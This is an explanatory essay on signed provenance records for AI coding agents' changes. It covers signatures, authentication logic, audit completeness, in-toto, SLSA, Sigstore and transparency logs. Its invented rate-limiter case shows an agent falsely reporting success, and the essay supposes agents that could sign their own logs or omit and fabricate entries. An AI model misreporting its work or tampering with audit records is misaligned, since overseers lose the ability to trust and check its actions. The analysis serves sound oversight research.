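# Provenance and attestation of AI agents' code changes, and whether the changes are correct

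## An agent's code change and the records made of it

Software provenance is information about a piece of software's source, its producer and the steps that made it. Programmers have long kept such information in version histories, review threads and build logs, mostly so that someone can later find out why a given line is there. Increasingly, organisations also sign this information, so that anyone who downloads a package can check who vouched for it and whether anyone has altered it on the way.

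AI coding agents have made these records more important and harder to interpret. A coding agent is a language model working inside a program, the harness, which gives the model a task, carries out the commands it issues (such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests) and returns the results until the model stops. The harness usually writes the log as well. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that the usual controls on code assume a reviewer or auditor can go back to the author named in a commit and ask about the change. When an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to ask. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, want signed records of the session to fill this gap, and several other groups have proposed something similar. How far such records justify trust in the code depends on which question they are used to answer.

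AI agents and other AI tools generate a large amount of code, though nobody knows exactly how much. On 22 April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and then approved by engineers. The figure was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Pichai also said that engineers now supervise teams of agents, where they used to prompt a model for completions. The share across the industry remains unmeasured, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The nearest substitute is a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools. Its 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

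Such percentages also depend on what one counts. An older Google Research post, *AI in software engineering at Google*, counted characters and found that AI autocomplete helped to complete half of them, while developers typed the other half. Autocomplete is very different from an agent writing a whole change while nobody watches. Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reported in October that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead of AI's share of the code. Dominguez (2026), in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours*, quotes Pichai calling that share "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code. Pichai instead pointed to rollbacks, the changes that engineers withdraw after release, which fell by a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. Rollbacks are closer than authorship to what users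 of the code care about, but they count only the faults that somebody noticed.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, returns 256 bits, which programmers usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing even one comma gives an unrelated one. Some different files must share a digest, because there are more possible files than digests, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. A digest can therefore identify one exact sequence of bytes. It doesn't show who made the file, because anyone can compute the digest of any file.

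A digital signature links a message to its maker. The signer has two matching keys, a private key *sk* that is kept secret and a public key *pk* that everyone may have. Signing a message *m* produces a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) and get yes or no. In practice the signer signs the digest of the message, so a signature of a few dozen or a few hundred bytes can cover a file of any size. If a single byte of the message changes, the answer becomes no, and nobody without the private key can feasibly make a signature that gets a yes.

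Logs need one thing more, since they consist of many entries whose order matters. In a hash chain the digest of each entry covers the entry itself together with the digest before it:

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃), and so on.

Altering the second entry changes h₂, which changes h₃ and every digest after it, so anyone who kept a copy of the final digest can detect the change. Git, the system in which most programmers keep their code, works this way. The identifier of each commit (a saved version of the code) is a digest that covers the files, the message, the author line and the previous commit's identifier. However, someone who controls the only copy of a chain can alter an entry and recompute everything after it, and the result will look valid. Transparency logs, which are public append-only lists, exist largely to address this problem. An event that nobody recorded also leaves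 no gap, because a chain links only the entries it has.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named party about a particular artifact or event. In the most common format, the in-toto statement, it has a subject (the artifact, identified by its digest), a type, and a body of claims. For instance, a build service might attest that the package with a given digest was built from a given commit with a given build script. That attestation contains provenance, but others cover different facts, such as that a package passed a virus scan. Provenance can also be recorded without an attestation, for example in an unsigned wiki note about where a library came from.

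### One change, from request to user

The following example is invented, including the fault and the figures. Its task, a rate limit on incoming orders, resembles one that Kainan and Hershman use to illustrate their record format.

A shop runs an orders service, a program that receives customers' orders over the network. A faulty script has been flooding it with requests, so a developer writes a ticket asking for a limit of 100 requests a minute on the service and assigns it to a coding agent. The agent reads the server code and adds a request counter in an ordinary variable. After 100 requests, the server refuses any more until the next minute begins. The agent also writes a test that starts the server, sends 101 requests and checks that the server accepts the first 100 and refuses the last. The test passes, and the agent tells the developer in its work report that the orders service now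 enforces a limit of 100 requests a minute and that the test passes.

In production, however, the shop runs four copies of the server program, with a load balancer distributing requests among them. Each copy is a separate process with its own memory, so each keeps its own counter and admits 100 requests a minute. When traffic spreads evenly, the service admits 400 a minute. The number of copies is set in a deployment file that the agent never opened. The test started only one process, for which the limit works as specified in the ticket.

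On its way to production the change collects records from a number of different writers.

| Step | Record | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket | Developer | The task, in a sentence or two |
| Agent session | Session log | Harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results |
| Agent session | Work report | Agent | What the agent did and what resulted |
| Commit | Git commit | Git, as the agent runs it | Files, message, author line, previous commit |
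| Review | Approval and check results | Hosting platform, when the reviewer approves | Who approved, when, and which checks passed |
| Build | Build provenance and bill of materials | Build service | Source commit, build steps and components of the package |
| Package | Registry entry | Registry | Name, version, digest and publishing account |
| User | Verification or deployment log | Installer or deployment system | Which signatures verified and what went live |

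Suppose that each writer signs its record, or that the system storing the record signs it, and that every signature verifies.

Some of these records establish less than they appear to. Git takes a commit's author line from the settings of whoever runs it, and the line may name the developer, the agent or both. Unless someone signs the commit, there is no evidence that the line is accurate. The commit also doesn't identify the model, harness or tools used to produce it. Kainan and Hershman note that a malicious tool or a bypassed approval can alter the outcome without appearing in the diff, the list of changed lines that a reviewer reads. The approval records the reviewer's name and the time, but not what the reviewer looked at. In the example, the reviewer sees a dozen sensible lines, a passing test and a confident report, and approves the change.

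Build records cover later steps. Build provenance ties the finished package to a commit, and the SLSA specification grades how well a build service protects that information. A bill of materials lists the package's components, so a company that learns of a vulnerable library can find every product that contains it. The list does not show which agent session introduced a change or whether a person reviewed it. Kainan and Hershman consider this the missing link and propose an additional signed statement that ties the session logs to the resulting commit. A gate, an automatic check at merge, release or deployment, would then refuse any change without the statement. They would put the gate on the delivery platform rather than in the harness, where most current controls sit, because the agent can reach the harness.

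The rate limiter would still have passed such a gate, because the statement would have been present, validly signed, and linked to the right sessions. Of the records in the table, only the work report contains a claim that the service enforces the limit. The others preserve that claim or concern something else.

### Five questions about the same change

Someone deciding whether to rely on the rate limiter might want to know who produced it, whether the record of how it was made has changed, whether that record is complete, whether its claims are true, and whether the code is correct. These questions have different answers in the example, though people often treat them as a single question of trust.

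The records are best at showing who produced the change. The session log identifies the model and the harness, the ticket identifies the developer who requested the change, and the build provenance identifies the service that made the package. If the orders team wants to know in six months where the counter came from, it can find out. This attributability is very useful after an incident. However, a verified signature identifies only a key, and linking that key to a person or an agent requires further assumptions.

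The digests match and the signatures verify, which shows that the session log, the commit and the package have not changed since they were signed. The same checks show that the work report is unaltered, including its false sentence.

Completeness is harder to verify because a missing entry leaves nothing to check. The example assumes that its log is complete. Suppose instead that the agent had first tried the server with four processes, watched 400 requests go through, and abandoned that run, and that the run's entries had been lost from the log before the harness signed it. The signature on the remaining entries would still verify. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that the signed wrapper in their own format exposes edits but does not prevent deletion, and that a valid signature does not show that the signer included every relevant fact. To detect the missing run, someone would need an independent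 record of the same events that neither the agent nor the harness could alter. The operating system's list of the processes it started might suffice if it met that condition.

The agent's claim that the test passed is true, but its claim that the service enforces a limit of 100 requests a minute is false. Nothing in the session log contradicts the false claim, because the agent never ran more than one process and never saw the limit fail. An auditor who compared the report with the log line by line would find that they agree. The evidence against the claim is in the deployment file, which is outside the session.

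The last question is whether the code is correct, meaning that it does what the ticket required. The ticket set a limit of 100 requests a minute for the service, but the code admits up to 400, so the code is wrong. Correctness is separate from whether the agent's report is true. The agent could have truthfully reported that each process now refuses requests after the hundredth, and that it had tested a single process, and the code would still be wrong. An agent can also falsely claim to have run a test on code that happens to work.

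Automatic policy checks do not close this gap. A policy engine like the one Kainan and Hershman describe can check fields in the record, such as whether it names an owner, whether the model is on an approved list, and whether a human review took place. They say this kind of check does not cover whether a change matches a requirement written in prose. They suggest a second, semantic engine to judge that from the logs, but in the example the logs would show no problem. To find the fault, someone would have to read the deployment file alongside the code, or run all four processes and count the requests. They would also need the ticket, because if the developer had asked for 100 requests a minute per process, the same code, with the same package digest, would have been correct.

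## What can be inferred from a valid signature

*Digital Signatures*, a summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists two assurances that a valid signature provides: the claimed signatory signed the information, and nobody modified it afterwards. Neither concerns whether the information is true. If the harness in the rate-limiter example signs the agent's work report, a reader needs further premises to conclude that the service enforces the limit. Cryptographers and logicians worked out most of these premises decades before coding agents existed.

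### The guarantee against forgery

The standard definition of a secure signature comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*. It takes the form of a contest. An attacker knows the public key and may ask the signer to sign messages m₁, m₂, …, m_q, choosing each one after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones. The attacker must then produce a message m* and a signature s* without the signer's help, and wins if

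Verify(pk, m*, s*) = yes, and m* is not among m₁, …, m_q.

A signature scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can forge a signed message with more than a negligible probability. A forgery counts as a break even if the message is gibberish.

The guarantee can't depend on the content of the messages, because the attacker chooses them. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a notary public, who must safely sign more or less arbitrary documents on demand. They also point out that getting the real signer to sign something is not forgery. So if text on a hostile web page leads a coding agent to write a false report, and the harness signs it, the signature is still genuine under their definition.

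The guarantee rests on two assumptions. One is that only the signer can use the private key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the security of the whole system depends on keeping that key secret, and a verifier must obtain several assurances before accepting a signature, including that the public key belongs to the claimed signatory. Without that assurance, in NIST's example, anyone could generate a key pair, sign a message and attribute it to the President of the United States. With a coding agent, who can use the private key depends on which programs can access it. If the agent's commands run with the same permissions as the harness, the agent can sign whatever it writes, and a valid signature shows only that some program on that machine produced the signature.

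The other assumption is that the algorithm is sound. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone who could forge signatures in their scheme could also factor certain large numbers into primes, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Other signature schemes depend on unproved assumptions of the same sort, and in 2026 AI systems weakened some of them:

- Google DeepMind's agents made signatures with old 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper to forge, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2048 bits, the minimum in the NIST standard, remain secure.
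- In July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme. The expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, as Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, recounts.
- On 30 November Anthropic published four papers, one of which describes new ways for a future quantum computer to attack ML-DSA, a current signature standard. The result poses no immediate threat, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

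The US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, but that nobody appears to have "cracked" the systems in use. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that government agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat.

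A signature that verifies today under a current standard is still good evidence of who signed. Signatures on logs that an auditor may read in ten years are weaker evidence, because if forging becomes easy by 2036, someone could then fabricate a signature dated 2026. Storing the log's digest with an outside party at the time of signing would help. Brömme (2026) notes in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that such an anchor shows that a commitment to the record existed by a given time.

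NIST warns that a failed verification also permits no inference about whether the data is correct, so code with an invalid signature can still be correct.

### From "A says s" to s

Suppose both assumptions hold. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1990) sets out which conclusions a recipient may draw from a message and which step uses each premise. Its logic concerns principals, which may be people, computers or services. "P believes X" means that P may act as though X is true, so the phrase can describe a server without implying that the server has a mind. "Q controls X" means that Q is an authority on X and that others should trust Q on it. Three of the logic's rules take a recipient from receiving a signed message to believing its content.

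| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Message meaning | P believes that K is Q's public key; P sees X signed with the matching private key | P believes that Q said X |
| Nonce verification | P believes that X is fresh; P believes that Q said X | P believes that Q believes X |
| Jurisdiction | P believes that Q controls X; P believes that Q believes X | P believes X |

The signature is used only in the message-meaning rule. The next rule, nonce verification, requires evidence that the message is recent, which protocols often supply with a nonce, a number used only once. It also requires that the sender believe the message. Burrows and colleagues assume that principals believe the statements they send, and they leave untrustworthy principals out of their analysis. The jurisdiction rule then requires that the sender be an authority on the matter.

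The manager who releases the orders service can establish that the agent said, in this session, that the service enforces a limit of 100 requests a minute. The manager can even accept that the agent was sincere, since its report agreed with everything in the session log. The manager still cannot conclude that the service enforces the limit without the premise that the agent is an authority on whether it does. That premise is false here, because the agent never opened the file that sets the number of processes.

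Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, express the same gap more compactly. They write "A says s" for a statement s that principal A makes, and define

A controls s := (A says s) ⊃ s,

where ⊃ means "if … then". The authority premise is thus exactly the missing step, written as an implication.

In their semantics, the step from "A says s" to s cannot be a law of logic. Each principal A and possible world w is assigned a set of worlds R_A(w), and "A says s" is true at w when s is true in every world in that set. The set need not contain w itself. For example, the limit might fail in the actual world w₀ but hold in a world w₁ where only one process runs. If R_A(w₀) contains only w₁, then "A says that the limit holds" is true at w₀, while "the limit holds" is false there. The implication therefore has to be an assumption about a particular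 speaker and a particular statement.

Even the link between a key and a name needs an assumption of this kind. In one of Abadi and colleagues' worked examples, a certification authority S signs the statement that a key speaks for B. A server that receives the statement must also assume that S controls such statements before it can attribute messages signed with that key to B. The calculus also has a notation for quotation, in which "B|A says s" means that B says that A says s. A work report signed by the harness has this form. To conclude s from it, the reader must treat the harness as an authority on what the agent reported and the agent as an authority on s. The signature and the harness's good design are relevant only to the first assumption.

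Confusion can arise in access control, the main subject of the 1993 paper. There, s is often a command, such as "the file should be deleted", and "A controls s" means that the server will carry out A's command. A repository that lets an agent merge changes has made the agent an authority on "this change should be merged" but not on "this change is correct", even though the same signature on the same commit may accompany both statements.

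The authority premise is much easier to defend for some statements than for others. A reviewer who signs "I approve this change" makes the statement true by signing it, and a well-run build service can determine directly which commit it built. But whether a change meets its specification depends on the code, the specification and the environment it runs in, and neither the agent nor the reviewer has authority over all of these. At best, each has evidence that a reader can ask to see.

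### Omitted events

A signed log whose entries are all true may still be incomplete, like the log that lost the four-process test run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., October 2026) formalizes this familiar concern in a set of short proofs. Its running example is an agent that sends emails, but the argument also applies to code.

A claim about an agent is auditable when someone has specified four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and their writers, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. "A person approved every change that the agent merged into the main branch in March" could be auditable once the company adds the version of its approval policy, the records and the rule. An auditor then returns one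 of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

An agent might have merged changes a and b in March, both approved by a person. Or it might also have merged a third change, c, that nobody approved and that the harness did not log. The signed log would be identical in both cases, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict on whether a person approved every merged change. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the two cases, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

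Zhao and colleagues generalise from this. If a violating action could be added to every world without changing the independent records that a rule uses, then a sound rule never returns "supported". To prove this, take any world with the given records. If the claim is false there, "supported" is wrong. If the claim is true, add a violating action that the audited party leaves out of its log. The records stay the same but the claim is now false, so the two-worlds argument applies. Signatures, hash chains and lodging the log's latest digest with an outside party do not change this, because they protect only the entries in the log.

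A similar proof applies to approvals. If the only evidence that a person approved a change is an entry written by the harness, the same entry could exist even if no person approved it. For code, the hosting platform's own record of an approval, tied to the commit's digest, could provide the missing evidence.

Disproving a claim that every merged change was approved takes far less evidence than proving it. An auditor needs evidence that one change was merged and an approval log, complete for the relevant period, that contains no approval for it. This disproves the claim no matter how many entries are missing from other records. To prove the claim, the company needs independent records that would have shown any violation.

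These proofs hold within a model that makes several assumptions. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions but never records one it did not take. Independent writers are accurate, and the audited party cannot alter their records. An approval recorded for a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. The assumption that nobody fabricates entries looks optimistic for coding agents, and an experiment that Zhao and colleagues cite planted fabrications in agent logs as well as omissions. Dropping that assumption would make it even harder for the signed log to support a claim, because more possible worlds would fit the same records. It would also weaken contradiction where the log's own entry is the only evidence that an action took place.

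The results also give only necessary conditions for support, so meeting them may not be enough. A record kept by the hosting platform helps only if no merge can bypass the platform. Merges into a protected branch probably come close to meeting this condition, so code is a relatively favourable case. Much of what happens inside a session, such as an abandoned test run, does not have to pass through the platform or anything like it.

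Brömme offers a practical measure of the problem, the ratio C = M / N, where N is the number of events that should have left a record and M is the number that did. Suppose the platform shows 40 merges, each of which should have a logged test run, and the log contains 38 of those runs. Coverage is then 95%. N must come from outside the log, because someone who counts only the merges mentioned in the log will find 38 out of 38. Even a ratio of 1 does not prove completeness, since it depends on how good the list of expected events is.

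All of this concerns policies whose compliance can be checked from records. Zhao and colleagues exclude rules that depend on meaning, and "the change does what the ticket requires" is such a rule.

### How far a signature should move an estimate

A reader who can't prove that a change is correct may still want to know how likely it is. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence E:

odds of correct to faulty after E = odds before × P(E | correct) / P(E | faulty).

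The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the evidence appears with correct changes than with faulty ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of an agent's changes are correct and the harness signs every change. Correct and faulty changes then always have a valid signature, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that a signed change is correct stay at 7 to 3.

A passed test, by contrast, is evidence that a change is correct. If a test passes 95% of correct changes and 20% of faulty ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises the odds that the change is correct to about 11 to 1.

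| Evidence required | Correct changes remaining | Faulty changes remaining | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Valid signature | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Signature and one passed test | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| The same, plus a second, independent test | 632 | 12 | 98% |
| The same, plus a second test with the same blind spot | 665 | 60 | 92% |

Two tests are independent in this sense only if a faulty change that passes the first is no more likely than any other faulty change to pass the second. A second test that misses exactly the same faults as the first adds nothing. Real pairs of tests usually fall somewhere between these two cases. If faulty changes that passed the first test pass the second 60% of the time instead of 20%, the share of correct changes is about 95%. In the rate-limiter example, a second test that also started only one server process would have missed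 the fault again, however carefully it was written.

The calculation assumed a single agent with a known average, but when agents' track records differ, a signature that identifies the agent is evidence about correctness. Suppose the changes come from two agents, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and the better agent produces a third of them. The overall share of correct changes is still 70%. A signature that identifies the better agent raises the estimate to 90%, almost as much as the test did, and one that identifies the other lowers it to 60%. If the change also passes the test, the estimates rise to about 98% and 88%. Without a reliable signature, nobody could use the agents' track records this way.

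However, the information comes from the track record. Somebody had to test the code, or watch it fail, to find out that one agent is right more often than the other. The signature lets a reader apply that finding to a new change, but only if it identifies something stable. If a vendor replaces the model and the agent keeps the same key, the 90% figure may no longer apply. A key alone does not establish that a deployed agent is the documented one. To check this, Zhao and colleagues would match the model, the versions of its tool definitions and each system control, such as the approval gate, against those in force. A record on small fixes also may not carry over to a change that depends on how many copies of a server are running.

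Signatures also help a company trace faulty changes and hold someone responsible for them, and neither use depends on inference. NIST describes non-repudiation as letting a recipient show a third party that the claimed signatory generated the signature. If a company learns that one version of an agent tends to keep counters in local memory, it can find and recall every change from that version, perhaps 40 out of 1,000. A sanction has no effect on an agent whose session has ended, but it may lead the agent's vendor or the team that runs it to take more care, which could raise the 70%. Both remedies start only after someone has discovered a fault, either by checking the code or because it failed in use.

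### Thompson's compiler

The arguments so far have assumed that a careful reader could at least inspect the code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson describes a way to compromise a program without leaving any trace in its source code.

The trick uses the compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary that a machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an older version compiles each new one. Thompson first shows that this lets a compiler's binary retain information that its source no longer contains. To add support for the symbol "\v", which stands for a vertical tab, a programmer writes the character's numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After installing the result, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v", and every later binary will still contain the number.

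Thompson then adds two pieces of hostile code. One detects the source of Unix's login command and compiles it so that it accepts an extra password known to the attacker. The other detects the source of the compiler and inserts both pieces into the new binary. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it and deletes the hostile code from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source of either the compiler or the login command with the installed binary produces a compromised program.

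Even with a full set of accurate modern records, that login program's binary would still admit the attacker. An honest author could sign the commit, a reviewer could read every line, and the build service could correctly attest that it produced the binary from that commit. The attestation establishes which source the build service used, but not whether the binary behaves as the source reads, because that depends on a compiler that somebody else built earlier. Thompson concludes that no amount of source-level checking protects against untrusted code, and that the same attack could sit in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

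In Thompson's example, the people who wrote the login program are trustworthy, but someone else has tampered with the compiler that builds it. A signature on a commit to the login program does not identify that person. The example therefore weakens the argument for provenance that the lecture's subtitle seems to make, which is that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important than trusting a statement that it is free of Trojan horses.

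Thompson later confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, according to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programming notes. It was discovered when someone noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. A doctoral dissertation, cited in a note in an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture, describes a systematic countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. A second compiler from another origin compiles the suspect compiler's source, and the resulting compiler then compiles the same source again. If the build process is deterministic, the final binary should match, bit for bit, the one that the suspect compiler makes from its own source. A mismatch means that something is wrong, but the check can miss hidden code that both compilers carry.

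## What SLSA, in-toto and transparency logs are designed to establish

Attackers rarely need anything as subtle as Thompson's compiler. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) describes how hackers broke into a web server and redirected downloads of the Linux Mint operating system to a modified disk image. Every package in the image had a signature, but users' computers did not verify the image as a whole. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification now at version 1.2, lists similar cases. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded it. At SolarWinds, an attacker compromised the build platform and made it add malicious behaviour during each build.

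In all three cases, users received something other than what the producers meant to ship. SLSA, in-toto and their supporting logs are designed mainly to detect such substitutions. The rate limiter involves no substitution, because users get the code the agent wrote and the reviewer approved.

### Layouts and links

Torres-Arias and colleagues designed in-toto to cover every step from source code to installed package. The project's owner writes and signs a layout, a file that lists the steps and, for each one, the authorized signing keys and the expected input and output files. The person or machine that carries out a step signs a record of it, called link metadata or a link. The link contains the command, the digests of the input files ("materials") and output files ("products"), and byproducts such as printed messages and the command's return value.

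A layout for the orders service might have three steps:

1. A developer tags a release, which fixes the source files.
2. A test server runs the tests on those files.
3. A build server turns the same files into a package.

One rule in this layout would require the build server's input files to match the files from the tagging step. If someone swaps a file in between, its digest in the build link differs from its digest in the tagging link, and verification fails.

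The user's computer verifies the package before installing it. It checks the owner's signature on the layout and the layout's expiry date. It then discards any link without a valid signature from a permitted key and checks that enough links remain for each step. One link is usually enough, but the owner can require more, so that two build servers, for example, must report the same result. Finally, the computer compares the files between steps and runs any inspections the layout specifies, such as unpacking the package to look for extra files.

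If all these checks pass, the permitted parties signed for every listed step and the files did not change between steps. This conclusion assumes that the owner's key and the other signing keys are safe, that developers' machines are free of attackers, and that there are no rogue developers. An attacker who steals the key for one step can forge links only for that step, so the damage depends on the step.

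Forged test results, which Torres-Arias and colleagues call fake-checks, are a particular problem because a test usually produces no files, so no later step contains a digest that depends on it. An attacker with the test server's key can sign a link that reports a pass, and the rules about files will not detect it. Requiring signed links from two test servers would at least force the attacker to steal two keys. In the rate limiter example, however, no forgery is needed, because the link would accurately record that the test ran and returned zero, the usual code for success.

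Torres-Arias and colleagues estimate that their three deployments of in-toto could have addressed between 83% and 100% of the historical supply chain attacks they considered. The sample includes only attacks, so the estimate doesn't cover accidental errors by the people or programs that write the code.

The parties a layout constrains must also not be able to change it. Witness, an open-source tool from the in-toto project, signs a record of each build step and checks it against a signed policy, which is much like a layout. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Witness* that the tool's tutorial uses the same key to sign the policy and the build records. In production, anyone who stole that key file could write both the records and the policy used to check them. Even if the keys were separate, a coding agent that could read both could do the same.

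### A provenance statement for the rate limiter

Many developers know in-toto only as a file format, and two of its maintainers wrote in a 2023 guest post for SLSA that some users were surprised to learn it was anything more. An in-toto statement contains a subject, a predicate, which is the body of claims, and a predicate type, which software uses to interpret the claims. An envelope holds the statement and its signature.

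A bare signature on a file could mean "I built this" or "I approve this for release", so the signer and verifier have to agree on the meaning in advance. An in-toto attestation includes a predicate type that makes the meaning explicit, which lets a single key sign many kinds of claim, such as a list of components, a code review or a set of test results.

SLSA defines a predicate type for build provenance. For the orders service, a shortened statement might contain the following invented values.

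| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | orders-service-2.4.tar.gz, digest 5e0b… | The package |
| Predicate type | SLSA build provenance, version 1 | How to read the fields below |
| Build type | The build service's release workflow | The template that the build followed |
| External parameters | Repository shop/orders, branch main, file release.yml | Choices made by whoever requested the build |
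| Resolved dependencies | Commit 3ac9… of shop/orders; base image 81f2… | The exact inputs that the build used |
| Builder ID | The hosted build service | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the record |
| Metadata | Run 1187, 14:02 to 14:06 on 3 March | Which run it was |

The build service wraps the statement in an envelope and signs it. No standard field describes the ticket, the agent or what the service being built is supposed to do. The commit digest covers every file in the repository, which may include the deployment file that sets the number of server processes. If so, the statement identifies the exact bytes that reveal the fault, but verification does not compare them with the ticket.

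To verify the statement, a user's software checks the signature against a list of trusted build platforms, checks that the subject's digest matches the package, and confirms the predicate type. It then compares the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with their expected values, which may come from the package's producer or from the first version the user installed. This comparison matters because an attacker can make a valid build from a different repository, in which case the signature would verify and only the unexpected repository name would expose the attack.

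SLSA lets the build itself report the provenance's subject, which is the package's digest, even though an attacker may control the build. A malicious build could claim to have produced a package it never made. SLSA accepts this because the build could have produced the package anyway by copying it from input to output. The false provenance would also name the wrong source repository, so a verifier that checks the repository would reject it.

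Provenance connects work on the source code to the package that users run. If someone fixes the rate-limiter fault and tests the new commit with four processes, provenance gives users good reason to think they are running the corrected version. Without it, even a thorough test of the source might be weak evidence of how the code in production behaves.

### Signing with Sigstore

Signatures require keys, and developers lose them, leak them or leave them where a build script can read them. Sigstore, a set of free signing services, avoids long-lived keys. Its method is known as keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. If the orders team's build service signs its provenance this way, the process has four steps:

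1. **Identity token.** The signing program obtains a short signed statement of its identity from an identity provider. For a build job, the token might identify the repository, the workflow file and the commit. For a person, it usually contains an email address.
2. **Short-lived certificate.** The program generates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. It also proves that it holds the private key. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity for ten minutes.
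3. **Signature.** The program signs the envelope with the private key and then discards the key.
4. **Log entry.** The program sends the signature, the certificate and the digest of the signed content to Sigstore's public transparency log, Rekor. The log returns evidence that it has included the entry.

By the time anyone installs the package, the certificate has expired. The verifier therefore needs a trusted timestamp, from the log or a separate timestamping service, to show that the program signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. The verifier also checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the identity is the expected one, and that the signature matches the content.

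With Sigstore, signing depends on who can obtain a token rather than who holds a key. A stolen key is useless after ten minutes, but anyone who can run code inside the build job, whether an intruder or a coding agent, may be able to request a token and sign as that job. The verifier also has to trust the identity provider, Fulcio and the source of the timestamp.

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, adopted this arrangement in 2023. According to SLSA, maintainers could upload provenance with their packages, and Sigstore's certificates let users check that a package came from the expected source repository.

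### Proofs from a transparency log

Verifying an old entry in a hash chain means recomputing everything that comes after it, which is impractical for a log with a billion entries. Transparency logs instead arrange the digests in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs until only one is left. For eight entries e₁ to e₈, let d₁ = H(e₁), d₂ = H(e₂) and so on. The log then computes

d₁₂ = H(d₁, d₂), d₃₄ = H(d₃, d₄), d₅₆ = H(d₅, d₆), d₇₈ = H(d₇, d₈)

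d₁₂₃₄ = H(d₁₂, d₃₄), d₅₆₇₈ = H(d₅₆, d₇₈)

root = H(d₁₂₃₄, d₅₆₇₈).

The log's operator signs the root of the tree. Changing any entry changes the root, just as it would change the last hash in a hash chain, but the tree allows two kinds of proof that are much shorter than a chain's.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the orders service's provenance is e₃. A verifier who has the entry can compute its hash, d₃, and the log supplies d₄, d₁₂ and d₅₆₇₈. The verifier computes d₃₄ from d₃ and d₄, then d₁₂₃₄ from d₁₂ and d₃₄, then the root from d₁₂₃₄ and d₅₆₇₈. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the tree. The proof takes three hashes for eight entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a log of about a billion entries needs 30.

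A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a verifier saved the root when the log had six entries. That root was H(d₁₂₃₄, d₅₆), and the root for eight entries is H(d₁₂₃₄, H(d₅₆, d₇₈)). The log supplies d₁₂₃₄, d₅₆ and d₇₈, and the verifier recomputes both roots from them. If the operator had since altered or removed e₂, d₁₂₃₄ would have changed, and nobody could feasibly find a set of hashes that gives both roots.

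These proofs don't stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees and showing one to users and the other to auditors. Each tree would pass its own consistency proofs, so someone has to compare the roots that different people receive. Like a hash chain, a Merkle tree also doesn't prove that its entries are true or that every event was submitted.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A transparency log doesn't prevent anyone from adding a bad entry. It deters misuse only if the person responsible expects somebody to find the entry and act on it. The oldest large system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Certificate authorities are supposed to check that an applicant controls the web address before issuing a certificate. The 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, motivated the system, and many browsers now reject a certificate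 unless there is evidence that it is in at least two public logs.

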